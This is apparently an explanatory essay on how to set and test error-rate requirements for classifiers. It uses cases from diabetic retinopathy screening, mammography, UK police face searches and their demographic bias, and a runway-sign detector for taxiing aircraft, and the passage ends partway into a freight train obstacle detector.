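The team calculated these results with a statistical model it had specified beforehand. The raw counts give similar rates. IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%).

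Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its sensitivity target of 85%. The estimate was above 85%, but its interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial showed that the true sensitivity is above 75% but not that it is above 85%. For specificity, even the lower end of the interval is above the target.

The lower end of the interval matters more than the estimate because it takes account of how many patients the trial tested. A trial that found the disease in seven of eight patients who had it would also report a sensitivity of about 87%, but with an interval from roughly 50% to almost 100%. In a trial with 198 diseased patients, a system with a true sensitivity of 82% would score 85% or more by luck about one time in eight. Under the rule that the trial used, a system with a true sensitivity of 75% would pass at most one time in 40. At the detection rate IDx-DR achieved, raising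 the lower end to 85% would have required about 870 patients with the disease.

The average also doesn't show which patients the software missed. It found everyone at level 43 or above, so at least 24 of its 25 misses were people at level 35, the lowest level it was meant to detect. The FDA accepted the risk of misses partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings give another chance to find it. Repeating the test on the same day would probably help much less, because when operators repeated the whole procedure ten times on each of 24 people, 23 got the same result every time.

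An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the reference standard. The laboratory experts had graded the same photographs that the software analyzed, whereas the readers in the trial had pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina. A required sensitivity therefore means little unless the requirement also includes a method for establishing who has the disease.

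### Rules for later products

With the authorisation, the FDA created a new class of device and wrote rules for it. Makers must report sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, each with a confidence interval. They must test how much the output varies with the operator and the camera. They must also justify treating several images from one patient as independent evidence. The rules set no limits on error rates, so each product has its own. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists acceptance criteria of more than 82% sensitivity and more than 87% specificity for a later competitor.

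The rules also require a protocol that defines how large a technical change must be before it could affect safety. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports that a new software version was cleared in 2022 on data from the original trial, with a sensitivity of 87.7% (82.2% to 92.0%). Reusing the data makes the comparison between the two versions fair, but it adds no new patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the company ran at eight primary care sites for a handheld camera that takes one image per eye.

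### The patients without a result

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. The reading centre could not grade 40 of them, and IDx-DR gave no usable answer for another 33, which left 819 for the main analysis. (The FDA summary gives the second number as 33 in one place and 38 in another.)

Ten of the 33 had the disease. How they affect the error rates depends on what happens to patients whose images the software rejects.

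| Treatment of the 33 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Sent home as if negative | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |
| Referred as if positive | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

If the doctor follows the label, the last row applies, and refusals reduce specificity somewhat but do not reduce sensitivity. If the clinic does nothing, the second row applies.

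Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case, in which the software was wrong about all 40 people whom the reading centre could not grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The lower end of that interval is only 1.7 points above the 75% floor.

Nearly half of the 73 people without a full result had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but Black participants made up 28% of the people with full results and 47% of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand trials.

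### The same classifier at 5% and 25% disease

As with pedestrians on a quieter road, a smaller share of positive results is right when the disease is rarer. If p is the share of tested people who have the disease, this share, the precision, is

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 people, with sensitivity fixed at 87% and specificity at 90%.

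| | 5% have the disease | 25% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 2,500 |
| Correct positive results | 435 | 2,175 |
| False positive results | 950 | 750 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 31% | 74% |
| Missed patients | 65 | 325 |
| Share of negative results that are right | 99.2% | 95.4% |

In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct, but a larger share of its participants had the disease than would in a typical clinic. Partway through, the team began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that it would have enough cases to measure sensitivity. Of the 500 participants recruited without this step, 97 (19%) had the disease. At that rate, about 68% of positive results would be correct.

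The figures from a Danish study are very close to those in the left-hand column. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a different program, RetinaLyze, at 10 general practices. Retinopathy of any degree was present in 19 of 336 eye images (5.7%), and specificity was 90.2%. Only 14 of the 45 positive results (31%) were correct.

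Even with a much better classifier, many positive results are wrong when the disease is rare. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 patients from about 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. For the most serious stages of retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. These stages were present in 3.7% of the gradable images, and only 51% of the positive results for them were right. Patients wrongly flagged as having these stages can still have moderate disease that needs a referral. The sample also left out images on which the three human graders did not agree, which are likely to be the hardest to classify.

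The harm from false positives depends on the health service. The FDA considered them a minor risk, because American guidelines already recommend a yearly visit to an eye specialist for everyone with diabetes. Where specialists are scarce, each unnecessary referral takes an appointment from someone else.

### Ordinary clinics

The trial obtained an answer for 96% of the people whom the reading centre could grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports an answer for 63% of 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not take usable images of 10.5% of the patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%.

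The hospital used IDx-DR outside the conditions set by the FDA. The patients were between 8 and 92 years old, some had already been treated for retinopathy, and staff used a second type of camera for some of them. Most importantly, to imitate a busy practice, Hunfeld and colleagues used no eye drops and did not let staff retake images that the software had rejected. In the American trial, the software accepted the images of 64.7% of participants at the first attempt, almost the same share as in Germany. This suggests that the trial's high success rate came largely from the retakes and eye drops, although the two groups of patients were quite different.

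The software failed most often for the patients who most needed an answer. Of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, at least 37% got no answer. Failures also depended on the photographer's skill. The software rejected 47% of a medical student's images on the student's first day with the camera, but none by the fourth day. After a break of more than six months, it rejected 19%.

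Some programs have the opposite fault of rejecting almost no images. RetinaLyze accepted every image from the Danish practices, but specialists who checked them afterwards found 18.6% too poor to grade. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that software at an Indian health centre recognised only 8% of the images that people had called ungradable, and that its sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 78.9%. Requiring a program to grade a high proportion of images is therefore not a good requirement by itself, since a program can meet it by grading images it should reject.

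Sensitivity in the Danish study was 73.7%, with a confidence interval from 51.2% to 88.2%. The standard formula gives this interval for 19 independent eyes. But many patients contributed both eyes, which tend to have the same disease and similar image problems, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The FDA's rule on several images from one patient is meant to prevent this underestimate.

The largest recent comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), tested eight commercial systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London, so its sampling error is very small. The maker of IDx-DR was one of 25 companies invited but did not take part. Four of the eight systems illustrate how software compares with England's existing standard for the people who grade these images,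 which is sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80%.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Visits flagged, of those referable or ungradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 95.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 75.2% |

Remidio was the only one of the eight to meet both parts of the human standard. But it also falls below 85% if visits that human graders found ungradable count as cases to catch, as in the last column.

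Rudnicka and colleagues nevertheless favour using such systems for a different task. The software would sort the images and human graders would look at every positive, so a false positive would take up a grader's time rather than lead to a hospital visit. For this task, the main danger is missing serious disease. Each of the eight systems flagged at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative disease, the most advanced stage. Human graders making the first assessment had caught 96.4% of the active cases at that stage.

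### A requirement set against radiologists

A regulator or health service can also require software to do no worse than current practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports a Swedish trial that tested this kind of requirement. The trial randomly split about 106,000 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each breast X-ray. In the other, software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

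The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of the last round. Some of these are tumours that the screening missed. The requirement, fixed in advance, was a rate with software no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The requirement was met because the upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

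Radiologists had a sensitivity of 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. These figures don't measure the error rate of the software alone. IDx-DR works without a radiologist, so its trial had to measure the software's own errors.

Requiring a minimum sensitivity can lead to the opposite decision from requiring software to do as well as people. In the Swedish trial, a minimum of 85% would have ruled out a method that found more cancers than two radiologists did. For retinopathy, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined the retina directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the ETDRS standard identifies. A comparison with doctors could therefore have been far too lenient, since software could have matched those in the first two studies while missing about two-thirds of cases.

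## Face searches and the rate of false matches

Software that looks for a suspect in a police database compares one photograph with millions of others, whereas IDx-DR gives one answer per patient. Each comparison could pick out the wrong person, so even a very low error rate per comparison can put several wrong people on the list in every search. The rate can also be much higher for some groups than for others, as a test of the software behind the UK's Police National Database found.

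### From two photographs to a decision

A face matcher uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. Engineers train the network so that two pictures of one person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software then calculates a similarity score from the two templates, a and b. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

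s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If templates had only two numbers, comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, 0.6) would give a score of 0.96, and comparing (0.6, 0.8) with (0.8, −0.6) would give 0. The software reports a match if the score is above the decision threshold.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. As in pedestrian detection, a higher threshold means fewer false matches and more false non-matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ongoing tests of face recognition software, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable. A threshold of 0.8 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which algorithm produced the scores.

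### One photograph against ten million

A passport gate makes a one-to-one check: it compares the traveller's face with the picture in the passport. At a false match rate of one in a million, a person using someone else's passport has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. Slides by Grother, who works on the NIST tests, chart how often an algorithm rejects the right person when its threshold is set to give this rate.

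A search of N images makes N such comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is N times the false match rate. In a database of 10 million faces, the passport gate's threshold would produce about 10 false matches per search. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99%. To keep false matches to one search in 100, the false match rate must be about one in a billion.

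| False match rate | Expected false matches, 180,000 images | 10 million images | 19 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.18 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0018 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00018 | 0.01 | 0.019 |

A requirement must also specify the denominator of the error rate. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that live cameras run by London's Metropolitan Police raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 10 were wrong. That is 0.5% of the alerts, but POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which makes sense only as a share of the millions of faces that passed the cameras.

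Simple multiplication assumes that the false match rate is the same for everyone. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives a version that allows for differences between groups:

FPIRᵢ = Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ nⱼ

FPIRᵢ is the false positive rate per search when the photograph shows someone from group i. FMRᵢⱼ is the false match rate between people from groups i and j, and nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the database. The formula holds while each false match rate is far below 1/nⱼ. Some search algorithms do not follow it because their errors do not grow in proportion to the size of the database.

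False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose table for one-to-one algorithms dates from 5 March 2025, breaks down false match and false non-match rates by age, sex and race. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists, compares two groups in the results of the top-performing system in March 2025. Women over 65 from West Africa had a false positive rate 358 times that of men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50.

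A ratio like this does not show whether either rate is acceptable. Suppose the men's rate is one in 100 million and the women's is therefore about one in 280,000. Both might be tolerable at a passport gate. But a search against 10 million people from the same group as the person searched for would return an average of 0.1 false matches for a man and about 36 for a woman.

NIST also tests database searches directly. Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reports that new entrants must now reach a required accuracy in one-to-one comparisons before they can take part.

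### The test of the UK police software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, the software that searches the UK's Police National Database. Police use the software after a crime to compare a still from a security camera or phone with photographs taken in custody. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the work from the laboratory, which is the national measurement institute.

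The test used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, film extras and police cadets). The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, 30,000 from each of six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the database also held another picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 searches it did not, so any match was false.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates when the person searched for is not in the database. The next table shows the results at each threshold the laboratory tried.

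| Threshold | Right person returned, when in the database | False match returned, when not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

As with SMIRK, the averages conceal large differences between groups.

| Person in the photograph | False match at 0.80 | False match at 0.85 | Right person returned at 0.90 |
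|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. Almost all the false matches for Black volunteers involved women, which a breakdown by ethnicity alone would not show. The rate was also higher for people under 42 than for older people.

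Press reports that Black women were almost 100 times as likely as white women to produce a false match are correct about the published figures, but the exact ratio is much less certain than the existence of a large gap. The white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.1%, which is what one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches.

The real database has roughly 19 million images, about 106 times as many as the one in the test. If false matches grew in proportion, the average of 2.7% at 0.80 would become almost three false matches per search. This is only a rough guide, because the real database has a different mix of people and the police often search with worse photographs.

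### A threshold raised and lowered again

The laboratory compared groups at a threshold of 0.80 because differences were large enough to measure there and the threshold was within the range of operational use. It did not say that the police use 0.80. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test does not give the police's setting either, but it reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's results, this figure was 99.0% at 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the police's setting is probably about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, the false match rate for Black women was 38.5%.

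The laboratory had given police chiefs its early findings in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. According to the council's documents, the change also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The Home Office and the council refused to name the threshold in use.

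Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The government published the findings on 4 December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard about them only the week before, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing.

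In response, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. However, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, from November 2026, says that forces will be able to introduce the new algorithm "from next year". The software being replaced, Cognitec's version 5.5, came out in 2020, and Cognitec has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

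### What zero errors can prove

At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false matches, but this doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one error. With no errors, therefore, testers can claim with 95% confidence that

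p ≤ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers need 3 million independent comparisons without a false match to support a requirement of at most one per million. If one false match occurs, they need about 4.7 million comparisons. A search of 10 million faces calls for a rate of one in a billion, and supporting that rate takes 3 billion comparisons without a false match.

The police test seems to come close to that. Its 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, each against about 180,000 images, amount to 704 million comparisons. If these were independent, the absence of errors at 0.90 would support a false match rate below one in 230 million. But they are not independent, because they involve only 401 volunteers, with about ten searches each, and the same custody photographs every time. If a volunteer closely resembles somebody in the database, most of the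 ten photographs may produce the same false match, and otherwise probably none will. A tenth photograph of the same volunteer therefore adds much less information than a photograph of a new person would.

At 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory reports a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the error rate of 2.7%. If the 3,914 searches were independent, the standard error would be about 0.26 points. A standard error of 0.5 points corresponds to only about 1,000 independent searches.

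A cautious tester would therefore count people rather than searches. For the result at 0.90, the rule of three then gives a bound of 3/401, or 0.75% of searches, instead of 3/3,914, or 0.08%. Both bounds apply to a database of 180,000 images. If errors grow in proportion to the database, even the 0.08% bound allows false matches in about 8% of searches against a database of 19 million images.

Testers can form many pairs from few people by comparing everyone with everyone else. With 2,450 people, this gives 3 million pairs, but each face appears in 2,449 of them. If no face may appear twice, 3 million pairs require 6 million people. Large government collections of photographs can supply that many, unlike a group of volunteers.

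Testers must also decide which pairs of photographs to count. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person usually do. The laboratory left these comparisons out of the false match results. That is reasonable if the requirement excludes twins, but the exclusion should then be written into it.

### An average limit or a limit for every group

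Suppose a police force required false matches in at most 1% of searches for people who are not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software would have failed, with an average of 2.7%. But the volunteers were a much more even mix of ethnic groups and sexes than the people the police arrest. Weighting the group rates by the arrest numbers in the laboratory's report gives an average of about 0.55%, so the software would have passed. The rate for Black women is 9.9% in both calculations.

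One argument for accepting an average limit is that a stricter one can miss more suspects. A threshold low enough to find most suspects helps to solve crimes, and the police treat a match as a lead for trained staff to check. After the threshold was raised, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", according to council documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey. Equal error rates would not produce equal outcomes either. The laboratory found that the mix of people in the search photographs can affect the mix on the candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does. Separate limits also require far more testing, because the rule of three applies to each group separately. A test of 60 Black women with no errors, counting each woman once, would support an upper bound no lower than 5%.

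The argument for separate limits starts with the person harmed by a false match, who is somebody in the database rather than the unknown person in the search photograph. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex, and the person wrongly matched may become a suspect. A low average rate of false matches doesn't protect that person. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

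The two sides also disagree about how far human checks reduce the harm. Police documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. But Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the arrest of a man named Choudhury. Thames Valley Police conceded that the arrest might have resulted from bias in the technology, even though officers had compared the images themselves. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, including that of a person who was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was visibly not pregnant.

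The British inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and acted inappropriately. Requirements for the software should therefore not depend on staff catching every error.

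How many correct matches are lost by raising the threshold depends on the quality of the photographs. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of correct matches fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. But the volunteers' photographs in that test were mostly sharp and well framed, and poor images get lower scores even when the match is right. In police use, a higher threshold reduced the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. That fall combines right matches with wrong ones, so it does not show how many real suspects the police missed.

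A higher threshold can also move the inequality from false matches to misses. At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any false matches, but the software found 99% of Asian men and only 83% of Black men. The limits for each group should therefore cover misses as well as false matches. An average can help in planning how many candidates staff will have to review, but it can't replace those limits.

The replacement algorithm has so far met a weaker standard. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the algorithm's test reports that it has settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which is easier to achieve with fewer volunteers. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software had a false match rate of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women, and the laboratory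 considered the differences at that threshold too small to be significant. If the upper end of the confidence interval for each group's error rate had to fall below a fixed limit, the standard would be harder to meet with fewer volunteers.

### What the law requires

The British government plans to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a police force from using a facial recognition system. The bill was not yet before Parliament in mid-November 2026. The plans do not specify how the technical standards will be set, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asks about this in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026).

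Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not bind British police, already requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers' instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the measures of accuracy they used. The article sets no maximum false match rate, so a supplier must justify its own figure. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people.

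The Act classifies remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for an unknown face, as high-risk. It exempts one-to-one checks used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the deadline for suppliers depends on the outcome of that proposal.

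## Runway signs and an aircraft's warning system

Civil aviation regulators already limit how often a failure of a given severity may occur, which gives a starting point for calculating an acceptable error rate for a classifier. The error limits for SMIRK and IDx-DR were not calculated this way. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses such a regulatory limit to calculate the share of images in which a neural network may miss a runway sign. Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, states each assumption, and the result depends heavily on one of them.

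### From a safety limit to two missed signs in 10,000

The network is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and the network looks for "No Entry" signs, which mark areas aircraft must not enter, such as a one-way taxiway or a service road. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the pilots. It could also brake by itself, but Pai studies only the warning. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the warning matters mainly when something distracts them.

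The target failure rate is fairly lenient because the pilots are the first safeguard. Aviation safety engineers classify each failure by its worst credible effect and set a maximum probability for each class. A 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, from which Pai takes the system and its basic numbers, rates a faulty warning as minor. A minor failure causes at most a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew, and it may occur at most once per 1,000 flight hours.

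A fault tree, a diagram that splits a failure into its possible causes, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. It allows the network to miss a sign in at most 4 of every 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two such signs in an average four-hour flight, and so halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it in effect a limit per sign.

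Putting a neural network into a fault tree breaks with convention. Engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware, which breaks down at random, and judge software by the rigour of its development. A trained network behaves like software in that the same image always produces the same answer. Pai argues that the randomness comes from the images. If e(x) is 1 when the network gets image x wrong and 0 when it gets it right, then

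P(failure) = Σₓ e(x) P(x)

where P(x) is how often image x occurs in service. A network that fails on images making up 10% of what the camera delivers has a failure probability of 10%, even though nothing inside it is random.

### Six detections in twelve images

The system warns the pilots only after it confirms a sign, which requires the network to detect the sign in at least six of 12 consecutive images. Those six do not have to be in a row.

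The number 12 comes from the 2024 assessment. Its inputs were a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), braking at 6 metres per second squared, three seconds for the pilot to react and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves 19 of the 85 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to find the sign, and 12 images in that time is roughly 10 per second.

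Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and suppose that every image is an independent trial, like a toss of a biased coin. A particular sequence with i misses and 12 − i detections then has probability pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. There are C(12, i) = 12! / (i! (12 − i)!) ways to arrange i misses among 12 images. The system fails when fewer than six images report the sign, which means seven or more misses, so

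P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image. At 10%, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.000047. The probability of eight to 12 misses adds 0.000003, for a total of 0.00005, or one sign in 20,000. This is a quarter of the permitted 2 in 10,000. The system reaches the limit at a miss rate of about 12.4%.

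Engineers could also change the number of detections required. Solving the formula for three possible rules gives these results:

| Images that must report the sign | Misses that cause a failure | Miss rate per image at which the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 6 or more | 8.3% |
| 6 of 12 | 7 or more | 12.4% |
| 5 of 12 | 8 or more | 17.3% |

Pai reads slightly higher values off a graph, 8.7% for the top row and 17.7% for the bottom row. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different formula and allowed a miss rate of 19% when at least five detections out of 12 were required. By the binomial formula, about 4 signs in 10,000 would then be missed, twice the limit.

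The rule in the bottom row places the lowest requirements on the network, but it needs fewer detections to confirm a sign, so it also confirms more signs that aren't there. Pai's model can't be used to estimate how many, because it assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that without limits on false positives the requirements are "more optimistic than they should be".

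The permitted miss rate also depends only weakly on the safety target. If regulators made the limit 100 times stricter, at 2 missed signs in a million, the permitted miss rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 6%. A failure takes at least seven misses, so the formula includes the miss rate p to the seventh power, and halving p cuts the failure probability by a factor of about 100. Raising p to the seventh power is valid only if the misses are independent.

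### A test with 26,393 samples

Pai limits the miss rate measured in a test to 10% and the true miss rate to 12.4%, then asks how large the test must be to keep the two rates close.

The answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples, each of them either a miss or a detection, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If this probability must not exceed δ, then

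2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ

and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001, the same order of magnitude as the safety objective, and sets ε to half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, which is 0.012. The right-hand side is ln(2,000) / 0.000288, or just over 26,392, so the test needs 26,393 samples. If a network misses 10% of them, engineers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%.

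Hoeffding's inequality requires many samples because it holds for any true miss rate. Pai notes that other methods, such as a normal approximation, need fewer. For a miss rate near 10%, the normal approximation gives about 6,800 samples at the same tolerance and confidence. Using the whole gap of 2.4 points as the tolerance would also cut Hoeffding's figure to a quarter.

Whether the samples are independent matters more than the choice of formula. Twelve images from one approach show the same sign in the same light. A cautious tester would therefore count approaches rather than images, as with the volunteers in the police test, and would include approaches at many airports.

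With that many approaches, engineers could test the limit of 2 in 10,000 directly. By the rule of three, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the limit with 95% confidence. For 99.9% confidence, they would need about 34,500. That is somewhat more than 26,393, but testing whole approaches requires no assumption about how one image relates to the next.

### One sign in ten, missed every time

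Suppose a network never recognises 10% of signs, perhaps because they are faded, and always recognises the rest. It misses the sign in 10% of images, so it meets the per-image requirement. But the system fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate. This calculation and the last two rows of the following table are not Pai's. The miss rate per image is 10% in every row.

| How the misses are spread | Signs the system fails to confirm | Compared with the limit |
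|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 10% for every sign | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter |
| 1 sign in 100 missed in 60% of its images, the rest in 9.5% | About 1 in 150 | 33 times |
| 1 sign in 10 missed in every image, the rest never | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

The middle row is a milder case, in which the network still finds the difficult signs in four images out of ten, but the system exceeds the limit by a wide margin. To stay within the limit, no more than a few signs in every 10,000 can be ones that the network misses in most images. A test that only counts images can't detect such a small group.

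Conditions at an airport make shared misses likely. As the aircraft moves from 85 metres to 66 metres away, the sign grows by less than a third in the picture. Dirt on the sign or glare from a low sun affects all 12 images. The network has no memory and always produces the same output for the same image, so it will usually make the same mistake on very similar images.

Differences in the miss rate are dangerous between signs, or between one day's weather and the next, but harmless within a single approach. If the miss rate for every sign were 20% in the six more distant images and zero in the six nearer ones, the average would again be 10%, but the network could never miss a sign seven times in one approach.

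Pai concedes that the images are correlated and that the condition for the binomial formula isn't met, but argues that the formula serves only to set requirements. For verification, Pai says engineers must use realistic, correlated image sequences and check the system against all ten requirements on the list, the first of which is the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", since they follow mathematically from it, and describes random misses as the tolerable worst case.

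The point about verification is sound, because a system that misses one sign in ten would fail Pai's first requirement in any reasonable test of whole approaches. The claim that the requirements meet the objective by construction is weaker. The derivation guarantees the result only if misses are independent, and a network can stay within the 10% limit with dependent misses that are much more harmful. If an aircraft maker buys the network from a supplier, a contract that only caps the miss rate per image at 10% doesn't protect the maker against such misses.

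Another of Pai's requirements might help. It limits the share of misses in a 12-image sequence to 0.187, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. If engineers apply this limit to every sequence, it allows at most two misses in 12 and so rules out a sign that the network misses in every image. However, a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 10% would exceed the limit in about 11% of sequences. If engineers apply it only to the average across sequences, it adds nothing to the 10% limit.

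### Six channels on a driverless freight train

A designer can also combine several detectors instead of several images. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023), Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska analyse a camera-based obstacle detector of this kind. It is for freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h under GoA 4, the highest grade of train automation, with no staff on board. The researchers accept at most one undetected obstacle in 10 million hours. They consider this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

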